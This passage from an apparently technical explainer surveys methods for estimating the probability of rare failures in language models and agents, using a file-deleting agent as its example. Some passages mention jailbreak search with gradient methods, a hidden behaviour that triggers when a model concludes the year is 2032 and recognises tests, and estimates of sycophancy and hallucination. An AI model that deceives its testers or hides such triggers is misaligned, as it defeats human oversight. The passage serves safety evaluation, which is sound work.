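Better search would reduce the number of zeros. ARC acknowledges that both methods are simple and that more advanced samplers might have done better, but it did not try them because it was more interested in methods based on activations. However, some events are too hard for any search to find. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible. The probability of the chosen code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes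 as random.

Later work on MHIS has made it faster, without solving this problem. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a workshop poster by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, uses a technique called delayed acceptance, which adds a quick gradient-based test to discard poor candidates before the model runs on them. *Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance* (2015) explains that the walk accepts fewer candidates because each now has to pass two tests, and that the method saves computation only if the quick test is a good approximation of the full one. In tests on a sample of 350 reference probabilities, Cao and colleagues cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with similar accuracy, and they also reduced it on the two- and four-layer models.

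Cao and colleagues also tried MHIS on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards but matters more to anyone hoping to use the method on a real system. Both the original and the faster version gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with 65,536 model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely reached the inputs that trigger the event.

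### Red-teaming and adversarial training

Importance sampling over inputs is closely related to red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton based MHIS's method for proposing replacement tokens on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to construct jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). An attacker can stop after finding one prompt that works, but as Yang and colleagues point out, one such prompt does not establish how often the failure occurs. An estimator has to find triggering inputs in known proportions, so that it can reweight them, and cover most of the ways the event can happen.

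Unlike ordinary red-teaming, importance sampling gives each triggering input a weight, and the weights show how much of the estimated probability comes from each kind of input. If requests to tidy a folder carried 90% of the total weight, the engineers would know to look there first, though the search may have missed other triggering inputs.

Importance sampling is similarly linked to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that made it fail. ARC wants to estimate low probabilities mainly in order to reduce them, by training a model until the estimate falls. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding triggering inputs and training on them, so it adds little to adversarial training. It also makes later estimates less reliable, because the same search will probably find fewer failures after the training, even if the model still fails on inputs that the search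 has always missed. If only one of the two models in a risk ratio has had this training, a difference between their estimates may partly reflect how well the search works on each.

### From random strings to real queries

Three features of the benchmark make these methods possible, and the file-deleting agent has none of them.

The tokens in each benchmark input are independent of one another. ITGIS requires this by definition, while MHIS uses it mainly because it makes replacement tokens easy to draw. ARC suggests that researchers could drop this assumption by generating the inputs with a second language model and adapting the methods.

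Both methods also require the probability of each input. A language model that generates inputs can supply these probabilities, but there is no formula for the probability that a user will send a particular request. The engineers could instead treat a log of a million past queries as the whole distribution, giving each a probability of one in a million. They could then run the riskier-looking queries more often and reweight the results. The estimate would not include any risk from queries not in the log.

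The output is a single token, so its logit measures how close an input is to triggering the event and has a gradient. ARC notes that a formal definition can cover more complex events. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". The engineers could define a forbidden deletion in the same way. But a long text of discrete tokens would separate the user's query from the judge's answer, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through discrete tokens, so the engineers would need some other score to guide the search.

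Because the agent's output is also random, no proposal over queries can make deletions more frequent than the highest elicitation probability of any query. If one query in 5,000 produces a deletion every time, a good proposal could make deletions happen in almost every run. If every query has an elicitation probability of 0.0002, any proposal gives an average of 2 deletions in 10,000 runs, and the engineers would have to change how the agent's outputs are sampled to see deletions more often.

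## Extrapolating from a model's activations

Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 code of its input. The only known way to find an input whose code begins with 30 zeros is to try about a billion inputs, but we can estimate the probability of such a code without searching. Each bit is 0 for about half of all inputs, and nobody has found a relationship between the bits, so the probability is about (1/2)^30, or one in a billion.

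This estimate relies on a presumption of independence, treating the bits as unrelated because there is no known reason to think otherwise. Wu and Hilton applied the same presumption to language models. A model computes activations and logits on every run, whether or not the event occurs. A researcher can therefore fit a distribution to them, as climate scientists do with temperatures, and calculate the event's probability under that distribution. The estimate can be above zero even if nobody has ever seen the event.

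### Fitting a Gaussian to one number

Wu and Hilton's simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each of 65,536 random inputs, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit. This difference is zero when the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the differences and uses the fraction of the curve above zero as its probability estimate. If the average difference is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above the average, and the estimate is about 3 in 10 million.

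This method is weak because its answer comes from a part of the curve with no data. In this example, a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2 would make the estimate almost ten times higher, and a tail that isn't Gaussian could change it by much more. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) recalled that when the team modeled logits as Gaussian, the curve fitted most of the values but not the tails.

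In the benchmark, Wu and Hilton replaced GLD's exact Gaussian formula with a similar one whose four constants they fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. Even with this advantage, GLD's average Itakura–Saito loss on the four-layer model was 2.48, barely better than the 2.62 of the best constant guess.

### Recombining n samples into n²

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution. It works as follows:

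1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activations, a vector of 512 numbers for each input.
2. Whiten the vectors: subtract the average vector, then apply a matrix that makes the 512 coordinates uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target token win, and call its direction d. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way for the target to win.
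4. Split each whitened vector into a part along d, called a, and a remainder, b, which covers the other 511 dimensions. Because of the whitening, a and b are uncorrelated.
5. Add every a to every b, which gives n² synthetic vectors.
6. Calculate the share of these vectors for which the target has the highest logit.

Hilton illustrates the recombination with a red triangle and a blue circle, which also yield a blue triangle and a red circle. The program doesn't have to build all the synthetic vectors, because for a given b, the values of a that make the model output the target form a single interval. The program can sort the a's once and then, for each b, look up how many fall inside the interval.

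How much QLD gains depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the event. Suppose both are single numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the event has probability p, which puts it about z = √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations out. The largest of n draws is typically about m = √(2 ln n). Recombination can pair the largest a with the largest b, so it starts to produce the event when n is large enough for that pair to meet the condition:

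| Condition for the event | Needed value of m | Samples needed | Samples for p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > z (no split) | z | p⁻¹ | 1 billion |
| a + 2b > √5·z (uneven split) | √5·z/3 | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |
| a + b > √2·z (even split) | z/√2 | p^(−1/2) | 32,000 |

When only a matters, recombination gains nothing over naive sampling. When a and b matter equally, it needs only the square root of the number of samples that naive sampling needs, and when they matter unequally, the number falls in between. In a real model, b has 511 dimensions and a has only one, so for most choices of d, b would have far more influence. Wu and Hilton therefore chose a d that matters unusually strongly for the target.

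The other requirement is that a and b be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a and b are each very large, in either direction, on 1 input in 1,000, and the model outputs the target only when both are large and positive. The true probability is 1 in 4,000 if a and b are large on the same inputs, with unrelated signs, and zero if they are never large on the same input. The correlation is zero in both cases, so QLD would give the same estimate, 1 in 4 million.

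On the benchmark, QLD did better than GLD but worse than either importance sampling method:

| Model | GLD | QLD | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.36 | 1.70 | 2.49 |
| 2 layers | 2.50 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| 4 layers | 2.48 | 2.16 | 2.62 |

After the fit, a typical QLD estimate on the four-layer model was off by a factor of about nine, compared with five for MHIS, judging by Wu and Hilton's squared log errors. Most of QLD's advantage over the constant came from English words, Spanish words and code starting with "if". It was hardly better than the constant on hexadecimal characters, capitalized code words and the letter-and-word pairs.

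When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its performance improved but then leveled off, still behind importance sampling. Enough samples would remove the error from an uneven split, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. More computing power can't fix that. (Their figures do undersell the method somewhat. Parulekar and Liu later found and fixed a bug in the search for d, which improved QLD's results.)

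QLD does require little compute. It reuses the same 65,536 runs for every target token, and after those runs, Parulekar and Liu's estimates took a median of only 1.3 seconds per target on the two-layer model.

### Raising a threshold step by step

Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), replaces the recombination with a gradual search through activation space. It gives each activation vector a score, s, equal to the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The event occurs when s reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at zero,

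P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) · …

Each factor is large enough to measure with a small sample. The program starts with 2,000 whitened activation vectors from real inputs, sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them score above it, and discards the rest. It copies survivors at random until it has 2,000 vectors again. To spread the copies out, the program moves each one through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds, because 0.4 to the power of 18 is about 10⁻⁷.

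The random steps have to visit activations in proportion to how likely they are, but there is no formula for the true distribution. Parulekar and Liu use a substitute in which each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This bell curve has heavy tails, with about 2,300 times as much probability as a Gaussian more than five standard deviations above the mean. So GA-AMLS also assumes independence, across all 512 coordinates, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. They see the improvement as making the assumption explicit, so that someone can test or replace it.

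GA-AMLS takes far more computation than QLD, with a median of 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model. By Parulekar and Liu's counts of arithmetic operations, one estimate takes roughly as much computation as eight million ordinary runs of that model. With that many runs, naive sampling could roughly measure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁶, which covers a good part of the benchmark. GA-AMLS would compare better on a large model, because it repeats only the last step of the network's computation.

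### Which activation method is more accurate

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors vary more from one target to another. Which method ranks higher depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. The table shows Parulekar and Liu's average losses on raw estimates, at the symmetric setting (α = 1.5) and at one that penalizes underestimates more (α = 2).

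| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

The reversal happens because the two losses weigh overestimates and underestimates differently. If we ignore the small constant ε, an estimate that is a thousand times too high or too low has a loss of about 59 at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the overestimate has a loss of about 6 and the underestimate 992, so a few large underestimates are enough to put GA-AMLS behind. In attribution, neither direction of error is obviously worse, so the α = 1.5 columns are the better guide.

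The results in those columns are not very encouraging either. The best loss in the table is 17, which is what a method would get if all its estimates were off by a factor of about 110. A loss of 47 corresponds to a factor of about 650. The averages give a lot of weight to the worst estimates, so a typical error is smaller, but someone investigating a single event can't tell whether their estimate is one of the bad ones.

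GA-AMLS's advantage also depends on how rare the target is. For targets that occurred at least 2,000 times in the reference runs (probabilities above about 5 in 10 million), QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models. GA-AMLS had the lower loss in every rarer group.

The deep underestimates were most common for hexadecimal inputs, which explain the near tie on the two-layer model. Without them, GA-AMLS's average loss there would be about 19, compared with 52 for QLD. Parulekar and Liu checked whether the random steps had failed to spread the copies out, and found that the scores lost their correlation within about 13 of the 900 steps. The shape of the assumed distribution mattered much more. With a Gaussian, the estimates for 11 of 12 hexadecimal targets were at least a thousand times too low. With t distributions, that number fell to 6 at ten degrees of freedom, 1 at five and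 none at three. Letting all the coordinates become extreme together, instead of independently, also removed the last failure at five degrees of freedom.

Repeating the estimate would not have revealed these failures to an investigator. Parulekar and Liu ran each method five times on 264 targets. The GA-AMLS estimates for a single target typically agreed to within about 25%, but the spread of errors across targets ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation. The error comes mainly from the assumed distribution, which is the same in every run, so close agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

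To apply either method to the file-deleting agent, the engineers would need a number that every run produces and that crosses a known threshold exactly when the event occurs. If the judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and answers "yes" or "no", they could use the difference between the logits of those two answers and extrapolate from the judge's activations. But records with no deletion might produce very different activations from records of a forbidden deletion, and a curve fitted to thousands of harmless runs would then be a poor guide to the rare bad ones. Parulekar and Liu tested only single tokens and leave multi-step failures to future work.

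### The dispute over the presumption of independence

ARC's interest in these methods extends well beyond QLD. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what ARC hopes to achieve. Suppose a catastrophe detector fires only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe all three conditions together.

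David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little more than a year, and the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains how that work left Matolcsi skeptical. One part, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), uses an almost identical example to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. No analysis of the model could determine how often they occur together, because that depends on the people writing the prompts.

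According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable for catching a scheming model, but doubts that it would help predict ordinary misbehavior, since a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger it. Attribution is closer to predicting ordinary misbehavior. The engineers want to know how often the agent deletes protected files for real users, and they couldn't learn that from an estimate that reflected only what the agent had learned. However, they have query logs, which the example leaves out. They could check millions of logged queries for the relevant properties without running the agent, and so measure the correlation directly, provided the combination isn't too rare to appear in the log.

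Matolcsi also points out that the 2024 experiments count against ARC's program, because the method inspired by its ideas did worse than the importance sampling baseline. Matolcsi thinks the broader problem may be impossible. Suppose someone prompts ChatGPT with ten random English words, and we want to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could lead to that ending that Matolcsi sees no way to estimate their total probability. If the model can search the web as it writes, the estimate also has to cover what it might find there. Matolcsi offers no proof that the problem is impossible, but the argument fits the agent's situation well, since what an agent does depends on the files and programs it encounters.

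In the 2025 talk, Hilton said that black-box methods, which treat the model mainly as something to run, were ahead of white-box methods, which analyze its internals. The distinction is blurry, since ITGIS and MHIS use gradients and QLD analyzes only the last layer. Hilton still argued for white-box methods because they could help with events that searches are bound to miss. For example, a model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could give it invented newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and recognize the test. With a good estimator, the tester would need only a distribution of articles with randomized names and details, some of which would be convincing. If the model had three internal checks, the estimator could determine that passing all three would trigger the bad behavior and assign that outcome a probability,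 even if nobody had found an article that passed them all.

This argument is strongest for deliberately hidden behavior. It is less clearly relevant to an accidental deletion, which has already happened once and which a search may find again. The estimator it describes also does not exist yet. When an audience member objected that real threats involve long interactions, Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle sampled text and calls to outside programs, and called the goal "scarily ambitious".

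### Estimates without any samples

ARC is now working toward a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any quantity that random sampling can estimate, there should be a method that reasons from the network's structure and estimates the quantity at least as accurately with the same amount of computation. The method may need advice about structure it could not find on its own, such as a hidden backdoor. QLD is not such a method, because it starts by running the model on random inputs.

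Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for a simple kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (Gabriel Wu, of the 2024 work, is a different person.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, alternates matrix multiplications with a simple function applied to each number separately. The paper studies untrained MLPs with random weights, whose inputs are lists of independent Gaussian numbers.

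Cumulant propagation describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, a series of summary statistics, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. In a wide random network, each activation is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is close to Gaussian and a few orders are enough.

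To test cumulant propagation on rare events, Wu and colleagues used networks with four hidden layers of 256 activations each and estimated the probability that a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. With that many samples, naive sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower than that threshold, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. It continued to beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold. Unlike QLD on the benchmark, it didn't need to be fitted to known answers.

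The result depends on the weights being random. Training builds structure into a network, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that specific higher-order departures from a Gaussian can then become much more important. A method that tracks only the low orders would miss them, but tracking every departure is infeasible, since a width of 256 already gives about 17 million combinations at order three and 4 billion at order four. ARC proposes giving the method advice about which departures to track and updating this advice with every step of training. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from one training step to the next, to be much harder.

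Progress on trained networks has been modest so far. In late 2025, ARC reported a partial solution for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights is trained. ARC's later *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* again deals with random instances of mathematical problems.

Language models differ from these networks in more than being trained. Transformers also contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and ARC lists even untrained transformers as an open problem. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than random MLPs, and a language model also reuses its weights for every token it writes. Cumulant propagation also starts from an exact mathematical description of the input distribution, but a developer has only a sample of what users have asked. Wu and colleagues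 name this as another key challenge.

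## Importance sampling over outputs, using an altered model

Cumulant propagation needs an exact description of the inputs, and nobody has one for real users' requests. An investigator can avoid this problem by holding the query fixed. Only the sampling of the output is then random, and the quantity to estimate is the query's elicitation probability. The exact probability of a given output is easy to get, because a language model computes a probability for every token it writes.

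Angell and colleagues had to sample Llama-3.1-8B up to 10,000 times to get a harmful answer to many of their harmful requests. Measuring such small probabilities by counting takes thousands of runs per request. Importance sampling can take far fewer, by drawing outputs from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then correcting for the alteration.

### The weight of a whole output

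The identity is the same as for inputs, with the altered model as the proposal. Let g(o | x) be the probability that the altered model gives output o to query x. The importance weight of the output is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w(o) = f1(o | x) / g(o | x) = product over tokens t of f1(o_t | x, earlier tokens) / g(o_t | x, earlier tokens)

The altered model writes the output, and the original model then computes its own probability for each token of that text. The estimate is the total weight of the outputs that the judge counts as the event, divided by the number of samples. For the counterfactual model, f0 replaces f1.

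Suppose that, for one query, the agent deletes a file only if it writes a forbidden command at one particular step. The factual agent writes the command with probability 0.0002, the altered agent writes it with probability 0.2, and their token probabilities are the same at every other step. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.0002 / 0.2 = 0.001. In 1,000 runs, the altered agent deletes the file about 200 times, so the estimate is 200 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0002, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Naive sampling would need 1.25 million runs to be as precise.

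An agent's record also contains text from other software, such as error messages. Given the same history, that software behaves the same way whichever model wrote the command, so its probabilities cancel and only the model's tokens affect the weight. The engineers can also draw a new query from their logs for each run, so that the weighted average estimates p1 for the logged queries without a separate estimate for each one.

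The example is idealized because the two models assign the same probability to every token but one. In practice, an alteration that changes one decision also slightly shifts the probabilities of many other tokens, and these shifts multiply across the output.

### Steering the model toward the event

Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering, which shifts its activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They find the direction by comparing the model's activations on examples with and without the behavior. Steering requires no training, and a single number sets its strength. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but moves the altered model further from the original, which makes the importance weights more uneven. Two other settings keep the models closer together.

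One of them mixes the two models at each token:

g_mix = (1 − α) · g + α · f1

Here α is between 0 and 1. Because g_mix is never smaller than α · f1, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α, and the altered model can still produce anything the original can. At α = 0.5, each ratio is at most 2. The weight of a 10-token output is then at most 1,024, but the bound for a 200-token output is about 10⁶⁰, which is too large to be useful.

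In the other setting, the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Every later token has a ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on those first few tokens, however long the output is. This works well for harmful requests if the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. It works less well for the file-deleting agent, because the agent may read and write for a long time before it decides to delete anything.

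To choose the three settings, Angell and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for designing proposals. They looked for the settings that come closest to the perfect proposal, which would produce only harmful outputs in their original proportions:

1. Generate outputs from altered models with randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the outputs that the judge calls harmful, and weight each one to reflect how likely the original model is to write it.
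3. For every candidate combination of settings, compute the weighted average of the log probabilities that it gives these outputs.
4. Use the combination with the highest average.

The third step needs no new sampling, because a model can compute the probability of text that another model wrote. They ran this search on 10% of the requests and used the resulting proposal for all of them. That proposal gave more accurate estimates than the other steering strengths they tried on each model. But a proposal gets credit in the search only for covering harmful outputs that appeared in the first step.

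The main test used the 313 harmful requests and five open models, with 1,000 samples per request from the altered model and 10,000 ordinary samples as the reference. Most estimates were close to their references. Angell and colleagues report that, across their tests, the method matched the references with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and estimated probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output.

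The 10,000-sample references are least reliable at such low probabilities, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a reference of zero from the comparison. This removed about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B. It also skews the comparison for the rarest events that remain. If the true probability of a harmful output is 10⁻⁵, the request is kept only if at least one of the 10,000 samples happens to be harmful, and its reference is then at least ten times too high.

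Angell and colleagues also tested ordinary questions, which are closer to an agent's routine work. They estimated how often two models were sycophantic (agreed with or flattered the user too readily) and how often they hallucinated (made up facts). For each trait they used 20 leading questions, such as one about an animal that does not exist. The judge, a larger language model, also scored coherence, so that garbled text from a steered model would not count. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait in both models.

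The method requires access to the model's activations, which the company's engineers have but an outside investigator may not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend the formula to reasoning and conversations, but every extra token the altered model writes adds another ratio to the product.

### Training the model toward the event

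Steering requires examples of the behavior, and the search for settings requires harmful outputs to turn up. Yang and colleagues point out that when an event is very rare, collecting examples of it is itself a rare-event problem. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, needs no such examples. Its proposal is the same model with small trained changes to its parameters (the numbers set by training).

The training needs a signal that exists even when the event does not occur. Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely and that has a gradient. When the event is that a certain token appears in the output, the surrogate is the average log probability of that token over all positions. A penalty for moving away from the original model balances it. Each training step works as follows:

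1. The current proposal writes 128 outputs.
2. The program computes the surrogate for each output, along with the divergence between the proposal's and the original model's next-token probabilities at every position.
3. It changes the proposal's weights to raise the surrogate minus λ times the total divergence.
4. It adjusts λ, making the penalty stronger if the importance weights have become too uneven and weaker if they are more even than necessary.

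After 300 steps, training stops and the final proposal writes new outputs for the estimate.

The measure of unevenness in the fourth step is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes as the number of samples that effectively contribute:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

A thousand samples with equal weights have an effective sample size of 1,000, but if one sample weighs as much as the other 999 combined, the effective sample size falls to about 4. Once at least a tenth of the outputs in a batch contain the event, Yang and colleagues aim for an effective sample size equal to 10% of the number of outputs that contain it.

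The balance between the surrogate and the penalty matters because the error has two sources. If r is the probability of the event under the proposal and N the number of samples, the relative variance of the estimate is

[(1 − r) + χ²] / (r · N)

The first term reflects how rarely the event occurs, and shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. The second, χ², measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the outputs that contain the event, and is zero if it makes them all more likely by the same factor. When Yang and colleagues fixed the penalty too low, the proposal collapsed onto a few outputs and its estimates were far too low. The event remained too rare when they fixed the penalty too high.

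They tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Each model had one fixed prompt that either asked for a story or began one, and outputs were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long. The table compares the number of runs needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column gives the computing time of naive sampling divided by that of the new method, including its training. The figure for the profanity score was calculated from the running times that Yang and colleagues measured.

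| Event in GPT-2 Small | Probability | Naive runs | Proposal runs | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| High profanity score, within 10 | 8.6 in 100,000 | 34,858 | 64 | 0.75 |
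| Three common words in any order, within 10 | 6.6 in 1,000 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |

For single-token events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the average saving was more than 800-fold at each of the three lengths and every level of accuracy shown. With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15.

For more common events, training a proposal takes longer than the sampling it saves. Training a GPT-2 proposal takes about as long as 46,000 ordinary runs. If the same held for the file-deleting agent, the engineers would do better to estimate p1 by counting deletions in ordinary runs of the factual model, since 15,000 runs would put 95% of their estimates within a factor of ten. Estimating the baseline would take 750,000 ordinary runs, so training a proposal could save up to a factor of 16. In the table,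 three tokens in any order has nearly the same probability as that baseline, and its saving was a factor of 11.

Yang and colleagues also trained proposals that could change only the activations or only the logits. These lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy rose, which suggests that being able to change the model's weights helps. Yang and colleagues did not directly compare their method with that of Angell and colleagues.

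The method did worse on the larger model and on more complex events. For single tokens in 10-token outputs, it needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2. Events with several tokens in any order were harder to estimate than events with a fixed order, because the proposal has to cover every order. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the method works on realistic failures, for which there are no precise reference values.

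Their surrogates were also unusually good, because a token's probability is almost the same thing as the event that the token appears. For an agent, they suggest using a step necessary for the failure as the surrogate. If the failure is gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command, the surrogate could reward the command alone. Some outputs would then contain a harmless deletion, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce one token, then used it for events that also required other tokens or that allowed alternatives to that token. The proposal still gave estimates, but the errors grew as the event differed more from the one it was trained for.

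### Why long outputs need so many samples

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples a given proposal needs. For a rare event, the number is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's outputs, restricted to those that contain the event, and the proposal:

D = average of ln[ f(o | event) / g(o) ] over the event outputs that the original model produces

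If the proposal is the original model itself, the ratio is always 1/p, so e^D is 1/p, as expected for naive sampling. A perfect proposal has a D of zero and needs a single sample. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use an identity that splits D into two parts, which gives

samples needed ≈ (1/r) · e^(D within the event)

The first factor is the number of runs needed to see one event under the proposal. The second measures how much the two models differ on outputs that contain the event, and it grows exponentially with output length if the models differ a little at every token.

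Suppose the altered agent deletes the file in 10% of its runs, and that in those runs the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token (nats are the units of divergence when the logarithms are natural). This is a small change, equivalent to turning a 50–50 choice between two tokens into a 43–57 choice at every token.

| Tokens written by the model | Divergence within the event | Extra factor | Runs needed |
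|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 nats | 7 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| 2,000 | 20 nats | 485 million | 4.9 billion |

By the same standard, naive sampling needs 250,000 runs to estimate the baseline probability of 4 in a million. Sampling from the altered model is thousands of times more efficient than naive sampling at 200 tokens, about as efficient at 1,000, and about 20,000 times less efficient at 2,000. An agent can easily write more than 2,000 tokens in a single task.

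These numbers are rough, particularly for long outputs, because they rely on an average and the ratio f(o | event)/g(o) can vary widely between outputs. Beh and colleagues proved that the sample size must be large compared with this ratio for nearly all of the original model's event outputs. If the differences between tokens are small and independent, about one in six event outputs of 2,000 tokens has a ratio more than 500 times e^D.

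Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have the same difficulty, because they often reweight outputs from a slightly different version of the model they are training. *VESPO* (2026) explains that the variance of a whole output's weight grows exponentially with the output's length. In the experiments behind *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), weights often reached the training software's safety limit of 485 million (a natural logarithm of 20), which is the same as the factor for 2,000 tokens in the table.

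A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is also small for such training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the average gap between the two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was 0.15 nats per token by the eleventh training step. The effective sample size had by then fallen below half the batch, even with each token weighted separately. If the gaps had followed a Gaussian distribution with the same average, the effective sample size would have been about 74% of the batch. The actual gaps were concentrated on a few tokens, which made the weights more uneven.

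Training programs often cap extreme weights, which introduces some bias. Capping is riskier when estimating a probability. The largest weights belong to outputs that the original model is much more likely to write than the altered one is, so capping them makes the estimate too low.

The engineers could do better by steering the agent only while it writes a command that affects files, and letting the original model write everything else. The weight would then depend on perhaps a few dozen tokens, even in a run of many thousands. This works only if steering at those moments is enough to make deletions common. If the agent's earlier reasoning has already determined what it will do, the engineers would have to alter that reasoning too.

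### Missed kinds of misbehavior

Under-coverage affects proposals over outputs as well as over inputs, even when the outputs are short and the weights are stable. Suppose nine-tenths of the counterfactual agent's forbidden deletions of protected files happen when it runs a clean-up script that removes more than it should, and the rest happen through direct delete commands. If the engineers train a proposal with a surrogate that rewards delete commands, the proposal may hardly ever run such a script. Their estimate of p0 will then usually be about 0.4 in a million, when the true value is 4 in a million.

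As with importance sampling over inputs, the estimates are right on average because an occasional one is far too high, but engineers who run the procedure once will almost certainly get a number that is too low. If the factual agent's deletions are mostly direct commands, their estimate of p1 will be about right, and they will calculate a risk ratio near 500 instead of 50.

The effective sample size cannot reveal this, because it depends only on the weights in the sample, and those can be almost equal even when the proposal produces only one kind of deletion. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which uses the effective sample size to tune the penalty but cannot use it to confirm that the proposal covers the event.

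The estimated standard error is no more reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweights them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true average of the weights is 1, but the average over 1,000 samples is usually less than half that, because the sequences with the largest weights are too rare to appear. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout their simulation, which ran to a million samples, and this made the average look more accurate than it was.

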